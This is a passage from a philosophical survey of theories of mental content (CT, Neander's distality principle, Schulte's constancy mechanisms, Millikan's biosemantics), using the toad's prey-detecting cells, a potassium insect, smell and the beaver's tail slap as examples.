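Martínez also starts from the whole set of properties, but he looks for what keeps them together. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a detector that goes on when something orange and round is near. Most such things in its surroundings are nutritious peaches. Selection could favour the detector only because being orange and round regularly went with being nutritious, and these properties kept occurring together because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. Some philosophers of science think that natural kinds are clusters of this sort, whose properties occur together because of an underlying mechanism. Martínez proposes that the detector represents the kind itself, so its content is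 *there is a peach here*, and it misrepresents when a cardboard orange sets it off.

The proposal suits an animal with one main food, but toads eat beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes. These animals belong to many separate lineages, and it isn't obvious that any one mechanism makes them all both narrow and nutritious. Artiga also argues that Martínez's proposal doesn't exclude patterns of light on the retina from the cluster, since those patterns regularly accompany the prey as well. A further criticism from Artiga is that simple properties such as redness, which animals surely can represent, may not form clusters at all.

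Artiga also holds that the candidate contents are related, but he relates them by explanation rather than by mechanism. Following Millikan's theory, he starts with the properties needed to explain how the consumer of the state succeeded in the past. The content is the property that best explains why the others occur together. To find it, he lists every ordered pair in which the first property helps to explain the second, and picks the property that comes first most often. If a dragonfly ate only mosquitoes, the content would clearly be *mosquito*, because being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, while being small does not explain why it is winged or nutritious.

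Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and Artiga accepts that their state has a somewhat disjunctive content: an aphid or a mosquito or a leafhopper, and so on. He regards *bug* as a fair approximation. The toad would presumably get a similar list. This makes content depend on what the animal eats, which Neander would resist. If a population of toads lived for long enough where earthworms were the only prey, their cells would come to represent earthworms, even if the connections in their visual system and the explanation of how they see had stayed the same.

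### Is there anything to settle?

These philosophers disagree about both what the toad's state represents and how to decide. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has several contents, each useful for explaining something different. We expect content to make sense of an animal's behaviour, which favours *food*, and also to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours the visible configuration. In simple animals these expectations conflict, and we have no further basis for deciding which matters more.

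Bergman compares this indeterminacy with vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but it is still useful because it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. The toad's firing likewise has a limited range of candidates, and nobody thinks it represents distant helicopters. If a word in our language were indeterminate between "fly" and "small dark moving thing", a talking frog could still act on hearing it. Bergman admits that the comparison is imperfect. Vague words usually have clear cases at both ends, whereas a representation might have no cases on which all its candidate contents agree.

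Artiga worries that if we accept indeterminacy in dragonflies, we will have to accept it in many unconscious states of the human brain, to which cognitive scientists assign definite contents. Bergman's reply concerns beliefs and relies on their connections to other states. A person can come to believe that there is a fly by many sensory routes and can use the belief in many ways, so no single trigger or behaviour competes with the fly as the belief's content. Learning strengthens the argument. Suppose that a frog learns to ignore small dark things that follow the pop of an air gun. If its state had meant only *small dark thing*, we would have to say that the frog had become worse at representing small dark things, although it has plainly become better at finding food.

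Bergman assumes that real frogs can learn little of this kind, so he thinks their states are indeterminate. Ewert's hand-fed toads learned to respond to a new sign of food, which makes the assumption doubtful, at least for toads. This only weakly supports *food* as the content, because learning might instead change what the state represents, from one set of triggers to another. Peter Schulte suggested this alternative to Bergman, and the hand-feeding experiments don't rule it out.

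It may be tolerable to say that the toad's cells have several contents if these are all properties of the worm, but it is harder to accept if they include the pattern of light on the toad's retina. Bergman is willing to treat that pattern as a marginal case of content. Neander wants the cells to represent something outside the toad, and the pattern is a serious rival to the content she prefers because a theory of visual processing has to mention it too.

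## Neander's distality principle and its tests

CT on its own gives the toad's T5(2) cells too many contents. Balthazar notes that Neander accepts that the visual system has the function of responding to every link in the chain from the worm-like object to the midbrain. He also notes that the phrase "in virtue of" excludes none of these links.

So CT implies that the firing represents that a small elongated thing is moving along its axis, that light in a certain pattern is reaching the eye, that the retina is in a certain state, and so on up to the neighbouring cells. If an experimenter projects a worm-shaped patch of light into the toad's eye, the firing represents the light and the retina correctly but the object incorrectly, and CT gives no reason to count it as accurate rather than mistaken, or the reverse.

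### Responding to one thing by responding to another

Neander deals with this by adding the *distality principle*, which depends on the order of means and ends. The toad's visual system responds to worm-like objects by responding to the light they reflect. It does not respond to light by responding to worm-like objects. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, the principle concerns a state R, a cause C, and another cause Q that lies nearer to R. The state has the content that C is present, and not that Q is present, if:

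1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to Q, this was because responding to Q was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

We can apply this to the toad one link at a time, starting at the cells. The visual system responds to the state of the retina by responding to signals in the optic nerve, so the cells' firing does not represent those signals. Responding to the state of the retina is a means of responding to the incoming light, and responding to the light is a means of responding to the small elongated thing. None of these steps works in reverse; for example, no ancestral toad did better by using worms to keep track of light.

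The sequence of candidates stops at the object because nothing beyond it qualifies under CT. Daylight helps cause the firing, since a worm in the dark reflects no light, but Collier reports Neander's answer that the cells are not sensitive to ambient light as such. The worm's parents are also causes, but the cells would fire just as readily at a strip of cardboard.

Neander applies the principle only after CT has supplied the candidates. Toads get food by responding to worm-like objects, not the other way round, so applying the principle to everything that selection favoured the visual system for would carry the content past the visible configuration to food, and perhaps on to survival. CT prevents this by excluding food at the start, because the cells are not sensitive to nutritional value. Mendelovici and Bourget describe the whole theory as having the form of an "if … else" instruction.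 If the system has the function of producing analogs, CDAT supplies the candidates, and otherwise CT does. In either case, the state represents the most distal candidate.

On Garson's version of the principle, if Q carries information about C but C carries none about Q, then C is the content. A worm-shaped pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, and the worm carries none about the pattern. This asymmetry holds only on Neander's causal definition of information, on which effects carry information about their causes. If information were correlation, the asymmetry would disappear, because whenever worms make the pattern more probable, the pattern also makes worms more probable.

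Even on the causal definition, Garson's version leaves out part of Neander's principle, which depends on what a response was good for as well as on the order of the causes. An imaginary animal has skin that dries out in strong light, and light-sensitive cells that make it burrow. The light comes from the sun, so it carries information about the sun, but the sun carries none about the light. If CT admits both as candidates, Garson's version implies that the cells represent a bright source in the sky. Neander's doesn't, because the light does the damage, and selection did not favour responding to the light as a means of tracking its source.

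### The data-processing inequality

Martínez objects that Neander's preference for distal content is hard to reconcile with a basic theorem of information theory. The theorem concerns *mutual information*, the amount by which learning about one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

Suppose that a worm-like object W is in front of a toad half the time. It usually produces a worm-shaped pattern Q on the retina, and the pattern usually produces a burst of firing R. Each link fails 10% of the time, in both directions, so that one object in ten leaves no pattern, and a pattern appears on one in ten of the occasions with no object. The same goes for the pattern and the firing. For two events that each happen half the time and fail to match with probability e, the mutual information is

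I = 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The firing and the retinal pattern fail to match 10% of the time. Since h(0.1) is about 0.47, the firing carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the pattern. The firing and the object fail to match when exactly one of the two links goes wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Since h(0.18) is about 0.68, the firing carries only roughly 0.32 bits about the object.

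Other error rates would change the numbers but could not reverse their order. As long as the object affects the cells only by way of the retina,

I(Q; R) = I(W; R) + I(Q; R | W).

The last term is the information that the firing carries about the pattern once we know whether the object is there. It is about 0.21 bits in the example and can never be negative, so the firing carries at least as much information about the nearer cause as about the farther one. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it closely resembles Roche and Sober's result about probabilities.

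Martínez uses the inequality against Neander's argument that the content is not *food*. Neander holds that the content should match a discrimination that normal toads can make, not one they only approximate. But in the example, the cells correctly indicate the retinal pattern 90% of the time and the object only 82% of the time. If approximating a discrimination isn't good enough, the retinal pattern looks like a better candidate than the worm-like thing Neander prefers.

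Some theories cannot avoid this result. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián discuss proposals by Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher on which a state represents, roughly, whatever it depends on most strongly statistically. Cells in the brain's face area depend more strongly on earlier cells in the same pathway than on faces, so these theories imply that they represent other brain cells, not faces as one would expect. Eliasmith adds a rule that a state can't represent anything connected to it by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the rule still allows a state to represent light, which is outside the system, and wrongly excludes states whose function is to represent other brain states.

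Neander's principle doesn't require a representation to carry more information about the distal cause than about the proximal one, because a means can be more reliable than its end. The heart circulates blood by contracting, and it contracts more reliably than it circulates blood, because an artery may be blocked. We still take circulating blood to be a function of the heart. Similarly, if the retinal pattern is the toad's means of responding to objects, we should expect the firing to be more closely connected to the pattern than to the objects.

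The principle applies only if the firing carries some information about the object. Suppose the link from object to retina fails 40% of the time, while the other link still fails 10% of the time. The firing then carries about 0.02 bits about the object and 0.53 bits about the pattern. If a successful lunge gains as much as a wasted one loses, toads with these cells do slightly better than toads that always lunge, never lunge or lunge at random. Selection could therefore still favour the cells for responding to objects. If the link from object to retina failed 50% of the time, the firing would carry no information about objects and the advantage would vanish.

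So the inequality does not refute the distality principle, but it limits how Neander can argue against *food*. She can no longer say in general that a state represents whatever the system discriminates best. She could use discrimination to choose between properties of the same object, and means and ends to choose between links in the chain. That position is coherent, but it implies that functions alone determine which link is represented. Artiga and Sebastián make a similar point about informational theories generally. If functions favour a distal cause and statistical dependence favours a proximal one, it is unclear what information contributes. Neander can accept this more easily than most, since by "information" she means causation.

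Collier agrees that the principle gives the right result for the toad but calls it ad hoc, since Neander gives little reason to adopt it apart from the problem it solves. He prefers Dretske's idea of *channel conditions*, the conditions between a source and a receiver that add no relevant information of their own, such as the wires between a fuel tank and its gauge. Similarly, a biologist who models how toads detect prey would hold the lighting constant and leave it out of the model.

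But the retina in the example does add information, because the firing carries 0.21 bits about the pattern that it doesn't carry about the object. Collier must say that these bits are irrelevant, and he says that natural selection determines what is relevant, which brings him close to Neander's position. Neander at least explains how selection determines this, and biologists order functions as means and ends for reasons that have nothing to do with mental content. But there is still no independent support for her further claim that, among the things a sensory state responds to, it represents the end and not the means.

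### Does the principle conflict with CT?

Neander chooses the option closer to what triggers the cells when deciding between the worm's shape and its food value, but the more distant option when deciding between the worm and the light. The Stanford entry lists two reviews that question whether these choices are consistent: Carolyn Price's *Teleosemantics re-examined* (2014) and Artiga's 2015 review of *Millikan and Her Critics*, the collection in which Neander published an early version of the principle.

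Artiga's argument has the same form as Neander's. Neander says that the toad's visual system responds to the worm-like thing by responding to something nearer, such as the light, and not the reverse. Artiga replies that it also responds to *worms* by responding to worm-like things, and not the reverse. If the first asymmetry shows that the firing represents the worm-like thing rather than the light, the second should show that it represents the worm rather than the worm-like thing.

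He also doubts that Neander can block the argument by appealing to what toads are able to tell apart. Toads can certainly distinguish worm-like things from other things, but the appeal needs an account of what counts as having that ability. Neander agrees that a mere correlation between the firing and worm-like things is not enough. If having the ability means doing what the visual system is supposed to do, we must already know the system's function, which is what we were trying to find out.

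Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, finds serious faults in Neander's theory but doesn't find it inconsistent. Neander applies CT first, and then applies the distality principle only to the candidates that CT allows, so a more distal candidate that CT excludes doesn't show that the two rules conflict. CT excludes being a worm because the cells would fire at anything else with the right shape and movement, and the distality principle therefore never applies to it.

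There is also a reason to apply CT before the distality principle. CT determines what a system is able to respond to, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that the system never had. The distality principle then determines which of the system's responses the others were for. Artiga can still ask why the toad does not respond to worms as such, given that worms usually set off the cells. But this is the earlier difficulty of whether "in virtue of" is precise enough for CT, and the distality principle does not affect it.

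### The potassium insect

CT does not rule out a hidden property if that property causes the visible one. Schulte invented a case of this kind, which Garson retells. A species of insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. (This is plausible, since flamingos get their pink from pigments in their food.) Toads need potassium, and they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The causal chain now begins inside the insect. Potassium makes it red, its redness affects the light it reflects, and the light affects the toad's retina and then its midbrain.

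CT could exclude *food* because an ordinary worm's food value does not give the worm its shape. But the potassium does give the insect its colour, so the toad's visual system responds to potassium, and selection favoured it for doing so. Potassium and redness are therefore both candidates. The system responded to potassium by responding to redness, not the other way round, so by the distality principle the toad's midbrain state represents that something rich in potassium is present, not that something red is.

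This result is awkward for Neander, who holds that sensory states represent visible surface features. According to the Stanford entry, mainstream theories of vision hold that a visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties. Neander and Schulte had both criticised Millikan's theory for implying that some simple animals represent the deeper, beneficial property without representing the surface at all. The distality principle has the same consequence for a toad that snaps at red insects.

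Neander might try to exclude potassium with the test she uses against *food*. Balthazar quotes her version, which compares two properties by imagining each without the other. The toad would snap at a potassium-poor insect painted red but not at a potassium-rich insect painted green, so redness passes the test and potassium fails.

But a worm-like object fails the same test when we compare it with the light. A projected pattern activates the cells when no object is there, and an object in total darkness does not activate them. If Neander uses the test to choose between links in a chain, she excludes the worm-like object along with the potassium, and the content becomes the light or the retina. If she uses it only for properties that don't cause one another, potassium remains a candidate and the distality principle selects it. She needs a further reason to treat the step from potassium to redness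 differently from the step from object to light.

Garson agrees that the case is a problem for Neander but denies that it is a version of the distality problem. He says everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the only dispute is whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium, which he classes as property indeterminacy. Price had called such cases the "far-out" version of the distality problem, and Schulte follows her. The case fits both descriptions, since being red and being rich in potassium are properties of the same insect and also successive links in a causal chain. Reclassifying it doesn't help Neander, because her distality principle still produces the unwanted content. As Garson says, she must either change the principle or accept that sensory states can represent hidden properties.

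If Neander's main reason for rejecting *food* as the content for ordinary toads was good, it is also a good reason to reject *potassium* here. She preferred surface features mainly because of vision science, and a scientist studying this toad would explain its vision much as Ewert's group explained the vision of real toads. The explanation would describe how the retina registers redness and how later cells combine that with shape and movement. Potassium would come in only when the scientist explained why the toad evolved to prefer red insects. Accepting *potassium* would still not be absurd, since the insect is imaginary and intuitions about what imaginary toads represent are weak evidence.

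### Smell

The Stanford entry reports that Schulte also thinks the principle goes wrong in some actual cases, and gives smell as the example. Suppose a fly finds rotting meat by its smell. As bacteria break down the meat, it gives off molecules that drift through the air, and some reach receptors on the fly's antennae. The chemical state of the meat causes the molecules to be in the air, so it can pass CT in the same way as the insect's potassium. The fly responds to the meat by responding to the molecules. By the distality principle, the fly's olfactory state therefore represents decay in an object that may be some distance upwind, not the molecules around its antennae.

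Whether this is a mistake is less clear than in the case of the insect. We say that we can smell the drains, so someone might accept that the fly's state represents rotting meat. But we also talk of smelling an odour that lingers in a room long after its source has gone. On Neander's principle, a system that evolved to find the source would misrepresent whenever it responded to a lingering odour, even though its receptors had detected the odour correctly. Neander thought it strange to attribute an error to the toad's visual system when it was working properly, but she would have to attribute such an error to the fly.

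Smell also raises a difficulty for the principle because the fly's causal chain has the same structure as the toad's. Molecules travel from the meat to the fly's antennae much as light travels from the worm to the toad's eye, and in each case the nearer cause is useful to the animal because of the farther one. If vision represents objects while smell represents what is in the air, the relation of means to ends can't explain the difference. Schulte tries to explain it by how a perceptual system deals with changes in its input.

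## Schulte's account: constancy mechanisms and normal causes

Schulte keeps CT but drops Neander's distality principle and relies instead on constancy mechanisms. A *constancy mechanism* is a perceptual process that gives the same output for the same distal property even when the sensory input varies. Someone watching a tennis ball fly towards them sees its size as roughly constant, although its image on the retina grows quickly. A sheet of white paper still looks white when we carry it from sunlight into a dim room. Schulte thinks the states these mechanisms produce represent distal things because no single sensory input accompanies them every time.

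A constancy mechanism has to work from retinal images that many different objects could have produced. A square table seen from a chair leaves a trapezium on the retina, but so might a trapezium-shaped table seen from above. According to Adams and Maher in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, vision scientists usually hold that unconscious, automatic processes solve this problem, each specialised for a property such as shape or colour. The processes work because animals live in a limited range of surroundings. Tables that change shape as we walk round them are rare, so a process that ignores that possibility will usually produce the right result.

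### Real size and retinal size

The angle θ that an object takes up in the visual field depends on its height s and its distance d:

θ = 2 arctan(s / 2d).

| Height of object | Distance | Visual angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 100 mm | 5.7° |
| 10 mm | 200 mm | 2.9° |
| 20 mm | 200 mm | 5.7° |

A detector of real size must respond in the same way to both 10-millimetre objects, although one takes up twice the angle of the other. It must respond differently to the 20-millimetre object, although this takes up the same angle as the nearer 10-millimetre one. So if R is the detector's state for "10 millimetres tall", R correlates with the object's height rather than with 5.7 degrees or any other single angle.

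To do this, the detector needs both the angle and some cue to distance, such as how the eye has to focus. At small angles, height is roughly distance multiplied by the angle in radians. This gives 10 for the small objects (100 × 0.1 and 200 × 0.05) and 20 for the large one (200 × 0.1).

Balthazar quotes Schulte's example of a toad whose T5(2) cells fire at an elongated object 1 centimetre high whether its retinal image is 2 degrees high or 32. By the formula above, those angles correspond to distances of about 29 centimetres and 1.7 centimetres. Ewert's recordings support the example, since the cells tracked real size in freely moving toads, though only visual angle in immobilised ones. If selection favoured the cells for responding to real size, then when an immobilised toad's cells respond alike to a small near square and a large distant one, Schulte's theory can count at least one of those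 responses as a misrepresentation of size.

### The three conditions

Schulte states his theory in terms of *normal causes*. A normal cause of R is a type of cause that was present whenever the system produced R in the circumstances that led selection to favour it. Among these causes, Schulte picks out the content of a perceptual state R by three conditions. R represents that D is present if:

1. a constancy mechanism produces R;
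2. D is the most natural of R's normal causes, which for Schulte means the least disjunctive; and
3. where several normal causes are equally natural, D is the most immediate of them, which means the nearest to R in the causal chain.

The constancy condition excludes particular patterns of light, retinal stimulation and nerve activity, because each occurs on only some of the occasions when the system produces R. Whenever the size detector produces R, however, the eye is in one of many states, such as an angle of 5.7 degrees with the distance cue for 100 millimetres, or an angle of 2.9 degrees with the cue for 200 millimetres. The disjunction of all these states is also a normal cause of R that meets the constancy condition. The naturalness condition excludes it, because "10 millimetres tall" describes what the occasions have in common without any "or".

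The immediacy condition excludes causes further back in the chain than the visible property. It has to come last because, if Schulte applied it before the naturalness condition, it would select the disjunction of eye states, or an even more proximal state in the optic nerve, and the theory would no longer assign distal contents.

### The insect and the fly again

The potassium insect, a problem case for Neander, shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the toad has colour constancy, so it recognises a red insect both at noon and at dusk. The light reaching its eye differs between noon and dusk, so no single pattern of light is a normal cause of its midbrain state. The disjunction of all those patterns is a normal cause, but an unnatural one. The remaining candidates are the insect's redness and its potassium. Garson reports that Schulte treats these as equally natural, so the immediacy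 condition favours redness, which is the nearer cause.

Neander chooses the farthest candidate that CT allows, whereas Schulte chooses the nearest one that is natural enough. His rule gives the surface property that Neander wanted.

Redness and potassium may not be equally natural, however. Many different surfaces look the same shade of red although they reflect light differently, and Balthazar notes that philosophers who identify colours with physical properties often treat each colour as a disjunction for this reason. If being rich in potassium, a chemical element, is less disjunctive than being red, the naturalness condition selects potassium, and the immediacy condition is never applied. Schulte could answer that these insects all turn red in the same way, so the toads responded to one particular way of reflecting light. This preserves the verdict, but only because the imaginary toads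 never encountered prey that were red in a different way.

The conditions also suggest a difference between sight and smell. Suppose a fly's olfactory system gives the same output for a given odour whether it is faint or strong. No single level of receptor activity is a normal cause of that output, but the presence of the odour molecules around the antennae is. The molecules are nearer than the rotting meat and at least as natural, so under the immediacy condition the output represents them. A fly that responds to a lingering odour after the meat has gone therefore makes no mistake. In vision, the light between the object and the eye changes with distance and illumination, so the nearest natural cause that stays the same is the object's surface.

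### Dretske's many routes

Dretske had used a similar idea in 1986 to extend his account beyond his bacterium, which has only one way of detecting where the oxygen is low. A hypothetical kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same internal state R. In Garson's account of the argument, R is not about the visual impression or the sound, because it is just as much about one as the other. The snake itself seems the only candidate for what R is about that isn't arbitrary.

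Dretske saw that this leaves the disjunction "visual impression or sound" as a candidate for what R represents. He replied that some animals can learn new signs of the same thing. If the rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, the smell will produce R too. Only a limited number of stimuli can produce R at any moment, but there is no fixed limit on how many could come to do so over time. Dretske concluded that R could represent the snake throughout the rat's life, but could not represent any disjunction of stimuli throughout it.

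Schulte points out that Dretske discussed constancy mechanisms in 1981, before he adopted teleosemantics, and that by 1986 he relied on learned associations instead. Garson doubts that this difference favours Schulte. Constancy mechanisms and Dretske's many routes both convert many inputs into one output. They differ in that, on all the standard examples Garson knows, a constancy mechanism works within one sense, while Dretske's routes may run through several. Schulte argues that constancy is required because no single input accompanies the state every time. The same is true of a rat that both sees and hears snakes, so Garson thinks the argument supports only the broader requirement that many inputs lead to one output, whether or not they come through one sense. He compares the argument to defending the view that knowledge is *justified* true belief with reasons that show only that knowledge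 is true belief.

Schulte might say that his theory needs only the narrower condition because it covers only sensory perception. Garson anticipates this and answers that, other things being equal, a theory is better if it explains more cases with the same idea. That may be a reason to look for a broader theory, but it does not show that Schulte is wrong about perception.

Schulte had another reason for caring about constancy, which Garson does not discuss. Tyler Burge had objected that teleosemantics counts far too many states as representations. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, replied by combining some of Burge's insights with a theory that focuses on the producer. Adams and Maher explain that Burge takes constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensory response. Having several routes to the same distal fact would not be enough for perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia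 of Philosophy entry mentions a plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light level changes. If both changes are signs of nightfall, the plant has two such routes, but few people would say that it perceives the night.

### Is naturalness an ad hoc condition?

Garson agrees that content should not be disjunctive, but complains that Schulte simply stipulates this to avoid an unwanted result. Garson thinks Dretske needs no such stipulation, because we can observe that some animals are able to learn new signs.

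One might object that Dretske also needs a stipulation, namely that only a content that stays the same over time counts. Otherwise R could represent, at each moment, the disjunction of whatever stimuli can produce it then. Garson accepts that Dretske's wording invites this objection and offers a different answer, based on the claim that content follows function. The species has a mechanism for producing R in response to whatever stimuli the learning process recruits, but no mechanism with the function of producing R in response to any particular list of stimuli. So a list of stimuli never correctly gives R's content, even at a single moment.

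This answer rules out lists of proximal stimuli, but not every proximal candidate. The description "a stimulus that the learning process has recruited" isn't a list, and it stays accurate as the rat learns new signs, yet it refers to stimuli at the rat's sense organs rather than to snakes. Garson would need a reason to prefer the snake to this candidate. He could say that the snake is more natural, but then he would be using the condition he criticised. Since he recommends combining Dretske's solution with Neander's general approach, he could also say that responding to recruited stimuli is a means of responding to snakes. In that case, the content would be distal because of Neander's distality principle rather than because of learning.

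Garson finds the immediacy condition plausible, but he thinks solving the distality problem does not require it, because he classes the potassium case as property indeterminacy. Even if he is right, a theory of content must still determine whether the state represents redness or potassium. Dretske's solution does not help, because learning new signs of an insect leaves both properties as candidates.

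Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's criticisms are mistaken and that the alternative based on Dretske is not viable. He says this alternative faces two fundamental problems, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions.

It is doubtful that enough perceptual states are open to new signs. Many sensory systems are innate, and a theory that requires learning seems to imply that their states have no determinate content. The Stanford entry raises this difficulty for Dretske's 1986 proposal and notes that by 1988 he appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement. The edge-detecting cells in our visual system are a hard case for Garson, since we do not seem to recruit sounds or smells to activate them.

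Learning might also change a system's functions. When the rat learns that a smell goes with snakes, the success of its new response could give its sensory system a new function, to produce R in response to that smell. If so, R would have one disjunctive content before the learning and a longer one afterwards, and no single content would need to cover both periods. Schulte had made a similar suggestion to Bergman about frogs. Garson can insist that the learning mechanism's general function, which natural selection established, takes priority over any function the rat acquires later. But Dretske himself wanted learning to establish functions, so a defender of his solution cannot easily dismiss those later functions.

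### What stays constant in the input

Schulte's own theory faces a difficulty in how constancy mechanisms work. Balthazar begins with a small correction. A species might have the capacity for colour constancy although its ancestors always lived under the same light. A surface of a given colour would then always have sent the same light to the eye, so both the colour and that light would have been present whenever the visual system produced R, and both would be normal causes. The ancestors must therefore have had a constancy mechanism and lived in surroundings that varied enough for them to use it. Balthazar does not think this harms the theory much.

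His main objection concerns ancestors who did use it. The light that a surface sends to the eye depends both on how brightly something illuminates the surface and on how much of that light the surface reflects:

light reaching the eye = illumination × reflectance.

The visual system receives only the product of illumination and reflectance, so a white surface in dim light and a grey one in bright light can give it the same input. Vision scientists call the task of recovering either factor from the product an *inverse projection problem*.

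One simple way to cope is to treat the brightest region in view as white and grade everything else against it. Researchers once proposed this rule as a real mechanism of colour constancy. Balthazar applies it to two surfaces that fill the field of view. Surface A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and surface B is middle grey, with a reflectance of 0.5.

| Illumination of A and B | Light from A and B | How A looks | How B looks |
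|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | white | middle grey |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | white | middle grey |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | grey | white |

When the illumination halves, the light from A falls from 6 to 3, but A still looks white because it is still the brightest region, and the visual system treats the brightest region as white. This is colour constancy, and no particular amount of light is a normal cause of the experience of white. When uneven illumination makes B the brightest region, the same rule produces an illusion in which B looks white although it is still grey.

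Balthazar points out that a feature of the proximal input stays the same in the first two rows, along with the white surface. The light from A is the brightest in the scene both times. This feature is present whenever the animal correctly sees something as white, so it meets the requirement that excluded particular amounts of light. It is even present in the illusion, when the white surface that the experience seems to represent is somewhere else. Constancy therefore does not rule out every proximal cause in favor of the distal one.

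The same reasoning applies to other constancy mechanisms. If x is the whole input to such a mechanism and f is the operation that the mechanism carries out, then every input that leads to R has the property that f(x) = R. In the size example, this property is that the visual angle multiplied by the distance that the cue indicates equals 10 millimetres. So for every such mechanism, some proximal property accompanies R as reliably as the distal one does, and the naturalness condition has to exclude it.

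Balthazar doubts that it can. Being the brightest region in view is a relation, but it is not a disjunction. Relations can also be natural, and philosophers commonly treat distance in space and time as a perfectly natural one. He adds that the distal causes of colour experience are relational too. In a simplified material he describes, electrons can jump to orbitals that are 2.2 or 3.0 electron volts higher, so the material absorbs light of those energies and reflects the rest. The absorption depends on the gap between an electron's energy and that of a vacant orbital rather than on the electron's energy alone, much as the eye's response depends on the brightness of one region relative to others.

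Schulte could say that the distal cause is the surface's reflectance, which is a disposition of the surface and not a relation between particles. But reflectance depends on electron jumps in some surfaces, on the vibration of bonded atoms in others, and in still others on tiny structures that make light waves reinforce or cancel one another. Philosophers disagree about whether a property with such varied physical bases is natural or is really a disjunction of them. Balthazar concludes that we have no good reason to call either the distal or the proximal property more natural than the other.

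The argument is stronger for colour than for size. Being 10 millimetres tall does not involve electron orbitals, and it is hard to find a less disjunctive description of what the near and distant objects share. The proximal counterpart also becomes less natural as the visual system uses more cues. If the toad can judge distance from focus, the difference between the images in its two eyes, and the way an object's image shifts as the toad moves, the cue to distance is itself a disjunction. Balthazar says that he could replace his simple rule with a more realistic mechanism without affecting his argument, but such a mechanism would probably respond to a more complicated property of the input, which is what Schulte needs. Schulte's theory then has the most difficulty with the simplest constancy mechanisms, which are the ones we should expect in simple animals.

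Neander's principle easily handles the case of Balthazar's two surfaces. The visual system responds to the brightest region as a means of responding to white surfaces, and not the reverse, so the experience represents the white surface. But if Schulte adopted this principle to rule out the proximal property, potassium would again be the content of the toad's state.

### Detectors without constancy

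As Balthazar presents the theory, a state is a perceptual representation with a determinate distal content only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Dretske's bacterium has no known mechanism of this kind, so when a bar magnet leads it away from the sediment, it does not misperceive anything, because it was not perceiving. The question of whether its magnets represent the sediment or the magnetic field therefore does not arise, at least as a question about perception. The Stanford entry suggests that we might be willing to accept this for bacteria, since the distality problem matters mainly because it also affects creatures like us.

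The condition would also exclude the pineal gland, and more clearly than Neander's appeal to systems that evolved to mirror the world does. An experimenter can test whether a system keeps its output steady while its input varies.

A system that converts many inputs into one output does not necessarily have a constancy mechanism. A mollusc may close its shell when the light drops suddenly, whether the day is bright or dull. The amounts of light differ, but the inputs all share a simple proximal property, the sudden drop. Adams and Maher define a constancy mechanism as one whose single response tracks a single type of *distal* stimulus. By that definition, we can't tell whether the mollusc has one until we know whether it is tracking the drop in light or a predator. An informational theory that relies on constancy must provide a way to settle this without already assuming that the response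 represents a predator. Schulte's can do so only if selection history and his naturalness condition together determine what the system tracks.

Constancy also comes in degrees. Balthazar's rule works only in even light, and other mechanisms work over wider or narrower ranges of conditions. If two related species differ only in the range they can handle, it seems odd that one should perceive objects while the other merely reacts to light. Schulte could accept borderline cases of perception, as biologists accept borderline cases of species.

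Adams and Maher argue that even a good constancy mechanism is not enough for representation. Burge denies that mere sensory responses are representations, but Adams and Maher think these responses differ too little from the outputs of constancy mechanisms for only the latter to be representational. This is a more serious problem for Burge than for Schulte. Burge wants constancy to explain how a perception can be accurate or inaccurate. He rejects explaining this by biological function, since a fast but inaccurate sense can be more useful than a slow but accurate one. Schulte explains the possibility of error by the system's function and needs constancy only to limit which states count as representations and to help pick out their contents.

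## Millikan's reply: content fixed by what the consumer needs

Neander and Schulte look for the content of the toad's state among that state's causes, whereas Ruth Millikan looks at what the toad does next. When the T5(2) cells fire, the toad lunges at a particular spot, and the lunge feeds it only if there is food at that spot. On Millikan's theory, known as biosemantics, the firing therefore represents food.

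### The beaver's splash

Millikan starts with a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has adapted to each other. One of her standard examples is the beaver's tail slap, which warns other beavers to dive for cover. The signal helps beavers only if others dive in response and if slaps are more likely when there is danger.

We find the content of a splash by starting with the consumers' function. Diving sometimes saved past beavers from predators, which helps to explain why beavers still dive, so the function of the response is to get them away from danger. We then ask how past dives did this. The explanation will include certain circumstances, which Millikan calls *Normal conditions*, with a capital N to show that they need not be common. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of sperm, very few of which ever fertilise an ovum, although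 those few explain why animals still produce them. Similarly, the dives that matter are the ones that saved a beaver's life, and they did so because there was danger nearby.

Suppose that beavers dive 100 times in response to a splash, and a predator is near only five of those times. If each escape adds 100 units of fitness and each needless dive subtracts 1, the dives gain 500 units and lose 95. Selection will preserve the habit, and the splash will represent danger even though 95% of splashes are false alarms. On a theory that identified the splash's content with whatever is most probable given the splash, it would mean that no predator is near.

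The last part of the theory is a *mapping rule*, which matches each sign in a set with its own condition for success. A splash at a certain place and time maps onto danger at that place and time. Honeybee dances vary in more ways. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. A longer waggle corresponds to a greater distance, and a waggle at an angle to a different direction. The correct rule is the one that past dances had to follow for the flights they prompted to reach nectar. Because the rule covers the whole set, it also gives content to dances that no bee has performed before. Neander needed an addition to her theory, CDAT, to get a similar result.

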